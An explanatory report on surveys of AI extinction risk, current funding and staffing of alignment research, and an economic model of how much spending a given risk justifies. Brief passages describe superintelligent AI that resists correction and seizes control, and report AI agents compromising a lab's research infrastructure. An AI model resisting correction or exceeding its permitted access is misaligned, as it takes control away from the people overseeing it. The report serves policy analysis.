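# How Much to Spend on AI Alignment Research When Extinction Risk Looks High

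## What is being decided, and how likely do experts think extinction is?

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot yet reliably tell from those numbers what goals, if any, the model has. A chatbot with the wrong goals is mostly a nuisance, but researchers worry far more about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might resist correction, take control of things people depend on, and in the worst case kill everyone.

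Many AI researchers have given a probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Plenty of these risk estimates, known in the field's slang as p(doom), are 10 percent or higher. People disagree about whether such estimates call for more money for alignment research, legal limits on AI development, both, or neither.

Safety research is a wider category that includes alignment, interpretability (studying the inside of a model to learn how it reaches its outputs), testing for dangerous abilities, and safeguards against misuse. Many budgets record only this wider category. Capability research makes models more powerful. Frontier development means training models more capable than any that exist. Compute means the chips and running time that developers use to train, study and serve models.

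### Two decisions

The decision is how much money, talent and compute alignment research should get. No single body makes it. A donor chooses how many grants to give, a company chooses how many staff and chips to move from other work, and a government chooses whether to fund public laboratories and university posts, and each can act without the others. If a donor doubles her grants and the danger turns out not to be real, she has wasted her own money but done very little harm to other people.

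The regulatory decision is whether governments should regulate, pace or halt frontier development. Regulation can be as mild as compulsory tests before a release. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance, short of an indefinite halt. A halt is a legally enforced stop, temporary or indefinite. All of these bind everyone under the law's jurisdiction, including people who dismiss the danger and people who would have benefited from stronger AI. One country's law may also not reach far enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that a halt would need global coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

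In 2026 there were concrete proposals both for pacing AI development and for halting it. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement urging the US government to help develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, in case AI begins improving itself faster than institutions can cope (Shivam, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would stop "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence outright. In a September poll, 68 percent of likely voters supported the bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

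AI researchers agree more about giving safety research higher priority than about how fast AI should progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of those asked about priorities, 70 percent wanted society to give safety research more weight than it had. Respondents were split roughly evenly on pace, even though the question didn't mention a legal halt. Asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose something slower than the current speed, 27 percent the current speed, and 38 percent something faster.

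### What the surveys found

Grace and her colleagues work with AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that ran almost the same survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They write to every author they can reach from certain conferences and journals, so the respondents are AI researchers in general, and few specialise in safety. The response rate in 2023 was 15 percent.

Each respondent in 2023 saw one of three questions about extinction, picked at random. The broadest asked for the probability that future advances in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome. The third repeated the broadest question but added the time limit "within the next 100 years". Separately, all respondents had to imagine that "high-level machine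 intelligence" exists and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". High-level machine intelligence meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The medians were 5 or 10 percent, and the means were mostly much higher. On the broadest question, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed those answers and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, and who weighs harms in proportion to their probability, should use the mean. The median describes the typical researcher, but it doesn't reflect how high the estimates above it are.

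The newest round dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian financial site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reported a median of 10 percent on the broadest question, double the 2023 figure, and a mean of 18.3 percent. The doubling overstates the change in opinion. The share of respondents who gave 10 percent or more was 47 percent on that question in 2023 and 51 percent in 2024, pooled over all three wordings. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median jumped from 5 to 10 percent once that share passed one half. The mean rose by only two percentage points. The response rate dropped to 10 percent, leaving 1,580 respondents after screening, and the researchers thought that staff of frontier companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the surveyed venues.

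The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, got much lower numbers. In 2022 it asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range forecasting questions, for the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent for superforecasters, 3 percent for AI experts, and 4.75 percent for experts on existential risk in general, according to the journal version of the AI Impacts paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025). The panels were small, and the 95 percent interval around the AI experts' median runs from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

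At the other end, the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject answered a version of the broad AI Impacts question before the talks began. Its median fell in the 40 to 60 percent band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap to attendees' self-selection, the organisers' addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question, the use of answer bands, and two more years of AI progress.

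| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| 661 AI authors, 2023 | Same outcome, through inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | Grace and colleagues |
| 655 AI authors, 2023 | Same outcome, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | Grace and colleagues |
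| 2,704 AI authors, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, supposing machines beat humans at every task | 5% | 9.0% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI authors, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 10% | 18.3% | Portfolio |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | not given | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | not given | Grace and colleagues |
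| Harvard event audience | Close to the first row, with "unimpeded" added | 40–60% | 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

Some of these rows are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet respondents who got the narrower question gave higher answers. The fourth row is also odd, because assuming that machines surpass humans at everything should raise the risk, but the mean there is the lowest of the four from 2023. The format probably explains part of this, since a person who has to divide 100 percent among five outcomes has less left for the worst one.

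Kauk also asked 241 language models the broad question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied much less than people's did. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations cited surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written, so they should not count as another panel of experts.

### What individual researchers have said

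Most of the figures that newspapers reported in September 2026 came from individuals. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years at more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* makes clear that Hubinger was giving his own view, not the company's, and that he called the risk from present models low. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported Hubinger's ten-year horizon correctly in the article, but the summary above it placed the risk in "this decade", which had only about four years left.

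Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC the same week that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", which International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes but most retellings omit. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as *An International Agreement* quotes him, which could happen with most people still alive.

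Some estimates are far higher. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 percent. In the same series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent, which he calls absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the interviewers admit their sample is unrepresentative, since the people who agreed to talk were mostly those with something to say. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally for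 superhuman AI built with present methods, which puts Soares well above 50 percent if somebody builds it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven such personal estimates, ranging from 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Part of the spread is honest disagreement about AI. Another part comes from people answering different questions.

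Estimates presented as extinction risk do not all refer to the same outcome. AI Impacts asks about extinction together with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes that literal extinction may make up only a small fraction of what respondents have in mind. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, spoke of "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, although Christiano's phrase does not mention extinction. The mildest of these outcomes appears in a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which more than 270 experts gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within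 five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the definition of such harm as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a severe hurricane can cause losses on that scale. These differences affect spending models, because a model that puts a price on deaths cannot count disempowerment as eight billion deaths if people remain alive.

Time horizons differ just as much. If the danger were the same every year, 10 percent per decade would compound to about 65 percent over a century, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Likewise, 10 percent per century would be only about 1 percent per decade. Nobody thinks the danger is constant. Most of it presumably falls around the time developers first build systems that can overpower people, if they ever do. Hubinger's 10 percent is still much more alarming than 10 percent with no time limit.

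Estimates of extinction risk also depend on conditions that people often leave unstated. Some estimators assume that superintelligence will exist, while others include the chance that nobody ever manages to build it. Most forecasters also describe the future they expect, in which laboratories keep doing safety research and governments perhaps step in. This last condition causes the most trouble in setting a budget, because a cost-benefit model starts from the risk if nobody spends anything.

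An invented researcher shows the size of the problem. She puts the chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century at 80 percent. If that happens and nobody does any more alignment research, she thinks extinction follows with a probability of 25 percent. She also expects funders to carry on much as they do now, and expects their research to halve the danger. Her estimate of the risk is then

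0.80 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 percent.

Without changing her beliefs, the researcher could also have answered 12.5 percent (if superintelligence is developed and research continues), 20 percent (if research stops) or 25 percent (if superintelligence is developed and research stops). If an economist takes her 10 percent for the risk without spending, and assumes that research can remove half of it, he will credit the whole research effort with a reduction of 5 percentage points. By the researcher's own estimates the reduction is 10 points, from 20 percent to 10, so he undervalues the effort by half. A donor who is thinking of adding to the existing budget needs a different number, because other people's money is already removing half of the 20 percent risk. She needs to know how much her extra grant would reduce the remaining 10 percent, and the researcher's answer doesn't include that.

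Expected regulation distorts risk estimates in the same way. Suppose a second researcher believes that unchecked development carries a 40 percent risk, but is 75 percent confident that governments will halt it in time and that a halt removes the danger. He also reports 10 percent, since a quarter of 40 is 10. A legislator who rejected a halt because 10 percent seemed too low to justify one would be removing the reason the estimate was low. In a comment on Hanania's essay *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader argues that some optimists may simply be predicting that governments will act.

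Few published estimates avoid this problem. Williams's 70 percent estimate explicitly excludes regulation and a coordinated slowdown, but not continued safety research. The MIT panel assumed that nobody would add to the safeguards already in place. The AI Impacts extinction questions contain no instructions about policy or research budgets, so each respondent makes different assumptions about the future.

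### Should anyone rely on these numbers?

One criticism of the surveys is that they prompt people to worry about extinction, or select for people who already do. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that the framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. If many sceptics also declined, the remaining sample would be more worried than experts as a whole.

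Grace has a fairly strong answer to the charge of selection bias. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, respondents received about $50 each, and roughly 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so the extinction questions did not drive many people away. The best evidence is that the median estimate was still 5 percent among respondents who had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines "a little" or "very little" thought. Activists flooding the survey cannot explain that result. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich's complaint about framing, since people who have barely considered a question are the most likely to be influenced by its wording.

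The wording of the question can change the answers greatly. In a related experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute's team, college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates who got the ordinary question. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent and would be unlikely to write 5. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas she would expect lower ones if careful thought made people less worried. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who find the idea silly tend to stop thinking about it, so those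 who continue are a selected group too.

Another objection is that knowing how to build AI is a different skill from forecasting its effects, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They found that the expected date of human-level AI shifted by decades depending on whether they asked about "tasks" or "occupations", and warn that such swings make even the group average a poor guide to the truth. In the December 2024 answers, the middle half of researchers ranged from 1 to 25 percent. Hanania concludes from this that researchers cannot agree on anything and that an outsider has no consensus to defer to.

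Despite these weaknesses, the surveys have some use. Whether a government allows frontier AI development or stops it, it is acting on a guess about how large the risk is, even if nobody writes that guess down. Grace argues that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She wants readers to treat the figures as rough and to study the problem more closely before acting on the exact values. It is false that nobody in the field takes the risk seriously. The surveys show that many ordinary AI researchers believe AI might permanently end human control, though they cannot settle whether the probability is nearer 1 percent or 20 percent.

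For the arguments about funding and regulation, a "high" risk means, by convention, an estimate of 10 percent or more. The typical AI author's estimate was roughly 10 percent at the end of 2024. Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger all give estimates of at least 10 percent, though each words the risk differently. The superforecasters' estimate in 2022 was about 0.4 percent.

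## How much money, talent and compute goes to alignment research now?

Philanthropic funders expect to commit roughly $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $550 million in 2025. Around 1,100 people worked on AI safety in September 2025, according to the latest count of the field. AI companies may well spend more than the donors, but they publish very little about their spending. Nearly all these figures cover safety research broadly, and often policy work too, so alignment research alone receives a good deal less.

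### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

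*Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million. Coefficient gave 80,000 Hours the number privately and is its main funder, so this isn't an independent check. Neither organisation explains the gap, though the higher figure may include policy grants that the lower one leaves out. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animals. That total is different from the $1 billion for AI in 2026.

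The other funders are much smaller, although several are growing quickly.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351–400 million | over $1 billion | Counts biosecurity separately |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly advises wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
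| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Includes the welfare of AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides the money |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Mostly academic research |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | New in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | no estimate | Pools money from several donors |
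| Manifund, Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot Impact | $9 million | at least $10 million | Mostly small grants |

Outside the first row, many of the 2026 figures are guesses. Longview's website showed a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. Doubling the growth over that half-year gives about $350 million for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and nobody outside knows how much of that will go to AI safety.

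Even the firm figures are commitments that grantees may take years to spend, so a billion dollars committed in 2026 will pay for much less than a billion dollars of research that year. Coefficient Giving approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Observer reported in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving's largest technical safety grant, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is for "up to" $160 million.

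People still quote some older totals. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Another common figure, about $100 million a year, was roughly right for 2022. That year Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $5 million. The FTX Future Fund promised another $20–32 million before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Compared with 2022, the total was about five times as large in 2025 and could be more than fifteen times as large in 2026.

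80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety a total of less than $5 billion by mid-2026. The total is probably far lower, since Coefficient Giving gives more than all other philanthropists combined and committed only $519 million across 2024 and 2025.

Alignment research may get more money from Anthropic and its co-founders. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the listing valuation, the company's pledge would be worth $75 billion. So far these gifts are only pledges, and none of the donors has to spend the money on AI safety.

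### Governments

The best-documented public programme is the Alignment Project, a grant fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. It began with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million (about $36 million). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects. These range from LawZero's work on an AI system with very little agency to economists' research on incentives for AI systems.

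Only part of the £27 million is government money. The backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, along with Canadian and Australian public bodies. OpenAI reports in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The fund is separate from what the institute spends on its own staff and experiments.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the most recent count of the field, counts 50 technical and 25 governance staff at the UK institute. It estimates 10 staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Both do a lot of model testing, so only some of these people work on alignment.

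### What the companies disclose

Anthropic is the only frontier company in these sources that reports what share of its compute goes to safety. In September 2026, it began publishing how it divides its chips between kinds of research, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

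Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $356 million on safety compute in those six months, or roughly $710 million a year. This estimate is only good to an order of magnitude, because one week may not be typical and Anthropic's category of research compute may not match the one Tom's Hardware used. If it is close, one company's safety compute costs more than all the philanthropists gave in 2025, even without counting salaries.

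Anthropic has not published how much it spends on safety research. It left the figure out of its draft prospectus but warned investors that safety competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI describes its investment in alignment and safety as heavy but gives no figure. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) details how its researchers use AI agents but doesn't give the share of compute, staff or money that goes to safety. In August 2026, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At the higher rate, one person would use up the smallest typical Alignment Project grant, £50,000, in about ten days.

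### How many people do the work

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's earlier count, for 2022, was 300 and 100. For the 2025 count, he found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. For groups with broader interests, he guessed the fraction working on AI safety. His lists contain 70 technical organisations, a few of them defunct, and 45 non-technical ones.

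This method misses people who work on safety without belonging to an organisation known for it. It also overcounts in places, though an academic who commented on the count thought the undercounting was larger. The technical list includes the training group Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. The count credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a member of the centre said perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI.

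The figures for companies look especially doubtful. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. If Anthropic had only 40 safety staff, the estimate of $710 million would mean almost $18 million of compute per person a year. Hiring between September 2025 and mid-2026 may explain some of the mismatch, but the count probably also left out many people whose work Anthropic classes as safety.

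Alignment researchers are a minority of the field's 1,100 people. Of the 620 people at active technical organisations, about 100 work at testing groups, about 120 at interpretability groups, and about 25 at security and forecasting groups. That leaves roughly 370 who could be doing alignment research, about a third of the field. This count is imprecise because the technical list puts each organisation in a single category, based on its main subject. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, and the 370 include staff of general training programmes.

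Money has recently grown faster than the workforce. The number of technical staff has risen by about 21 percent a year on one author's fitted curve, while Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled from 2024 to 2025 and are set to more than double again. Grantmakers are scarce as well. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do the job, and Coefficient says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve.

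### Why the totals are uncertain

Funders give to one another, so adding up their totals counts some dollars twice. Lightcone Commons got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose giving is already counted in other rows of the table. About 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. Adding research groups' budgets to funders' grants also counts some dollars twice. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main backers. Those dollars are probably in the funders' totals already.

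Funders also define AI safety differently. Coefficient's AI total excludes its biosecurity grants, which come to more than $150 million so far in 2026, but the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation includes biosecurity. Tallinn's priorities include legal speed limits on AI and off-switches as well as research. Philanthropy also supported a successful campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws, which 80,000 Hours lists among the field's most influential work. People who want regulation may welcome that spending, but it doesn't fund alignment research.

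Company work is harder to classify because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful, as training it to follow instructions does. Suppose 10 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to work that served both purposes equally. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share would still be 6 percent, but counting all the shared work as safety would raise it to 16 percent for the same week.

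Security work is just as hard to classify. After AI agents compromised part of its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI used most of one class of experiments on its newest models to test safety and security improvements. That work made the research environment safer, and it also allowed capability research to resume.

### Compared with the rest of AI

The definition of alignment makes a large difference to any comparison with AI companies' spending. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Under a broad definition, which counts everything that donors call AI safety, philanthropy came to about $550 million:

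$550 million ÷ $12.65 billion ≈ 4.3 percent, or $1 for every $23 that Anthropic spent.

Under a narrow definition, only alignment research counts. If money follows people, about a third of the $550 million went to it:

$183 million ÷ $12.65 billion ≈ 1.4 percent, or $1 for every $69.

The assumption that spending is proportional to headcount is crude, since technical researchers need compute and policy analysts mostly don't. Anthropic's expenses are also a flawed denominator, because they include the company's own safety research and the cost of serving customers.

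Only the rougher 2026 figures allow a comparison with capability research alone. If 94 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to capability work all year, at the rate of the first half, it would cost about $11 billion. That is around six times what all the philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026, and it excludes salaries and all other companies' spending.

The research firm Gartner projects worldwide AI spending of $2.52 trillion in 2026, according to Mint's *Who's really making money from the AI boom*. That total includes much more than capital spending or research. Safety philanthropy, broadly defined, would equal about 7 cents for every $100 of it.

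## How much spending does a given risk of extinction justify?

Many governments use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Economists calculate it from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying. They ask people, or they look at what buyers pay for smoke alarms and the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of about that size.

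In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to extinction. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. US output per person is about $86,000 a year, so removing a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI would be worth more than a year of the country's GDP. Spread over two decades, that comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. The calculation counts only the value that people alive today place on their own survival.

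The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, which no amount of spending can do. How much to spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, so Jones builds a model that includes this effect.

### Jones's model

Jones imagines one typical person who stands for the whole population. She has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, c. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years, when AI either kills everyone or doesn't. She chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

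u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] · β · V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction when everyone spends x, and V is the value of the life she has left if she survives. The discount factor β makes later years count slightly less than earlier ones. The risk falls with spending like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx)

With no spending, the exponential term equals 1 and the risk is δ₀. As spending grows, the term shrinks towards zero and the risk falls towards (1 − φ)δ₀, the part that spending cannot remove.

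| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk with no spending at all | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Mitigable share: the fraction of the risk that unlimited spending would remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Fraction of the mitigable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| α | Effectiveness of spending, which Jones works out from ξ and T | see below | follows from ξ and T |
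| N | Number of people who each spend x | scaled to 1 | fixed |
| T | Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5–20 |
| V | Value of remaining life, before adjustments | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 for each year | 0.99 for each year |
| θ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 2 | fixed |

The risk estimates in surveys are not quite δ₀, since most respondents presumably forecast a world in which safety research continues.

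Jones guesses that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk, which at baseline would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The effectiveness of spending is then αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ) = −10 · ln(0.5) ≈ 6.93. To value life in years of consumption, he divides $10 million by average US consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180. A typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left to live but will have only 30 left when the danger comes, so Jones takes three quarters of the 180 years and discounts the result by ten years, which gives 180 × 0.75 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 122.

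At the best level of spending, one more dollar does equal good whether she consumes it or spends it on safety. This is the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the satisfaction from the last dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that one more dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones also rearranges the condition so that the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals a product of three things: the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent rise in spending, the risk itself, and the value of life measured in consumption. He scales income to 1, so x becomes a share of GDP, s. With the baseline numbers the condition is

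exp(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)² ≈ 4.23(1 − s)².

Both sides come to about 3 when s is 0.158, so the answer is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

### Jones's results

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is mitigable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
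| 80% of the risk is mitigable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

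Doubling the risk from 1 to 2 percent raises the justified spending by less than half, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and each further cut in consumption hurts people more. More effective spending can also justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the mitigable risk rather than 50, most of the reduction comes at lower levels of spending, and the best share of GDP to spend falls to 12.5 percent.

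Jones doesn't claim to know any of these inputs, so he ran the model ten million times with random values from the ranges in the first table. Mean optimal spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65.1 percent of the runs, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP, and in 33.1 percent it was worth spending nothing. When he drew the risk from 0 to 10 percent instead, the mean rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 percent. These results depend on the ranges he chose and on treating every value in a range as equally likely, which no evidence supports. For example, a mitigable share of 90 percent comes up as often as one of 10 percent.

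Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does more good as consumption. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × T × (value of removing all the mitigable risk) < 1.

At baseline, removing the mitigable half of a 1 percent risk is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 ≈ 0.6 of a year's GDP. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so some spending is worthwhile. It falls below 1 if the money is five times less effective, if the mitigable share is five times smaller, or if the risk is only 0.1 percent. Without the approximation, spending stops being worthwhile below a risk of about 0.24 percent. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent covered the whole period to 2100, so if they spread it evenly over the decades, their risk for the next ten years would be well under that threshold.

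### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

The published percentages are too high because the equation counts the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Jones values removing all the mitigable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, yet spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost 1.58 years' GDP, more than twice as much.

The mistake is in the units. An effectiveness of 6.93 is correct for a decade of spending, because spending 10 percent of GDP each year for ten years adds up to one year's GDP and removes half of the mitigable risk. But the 122 is in single years of consumption. The equation therefore compares the value of her life with one year of reduced consumption, although her consumption would be reduced for ten years.

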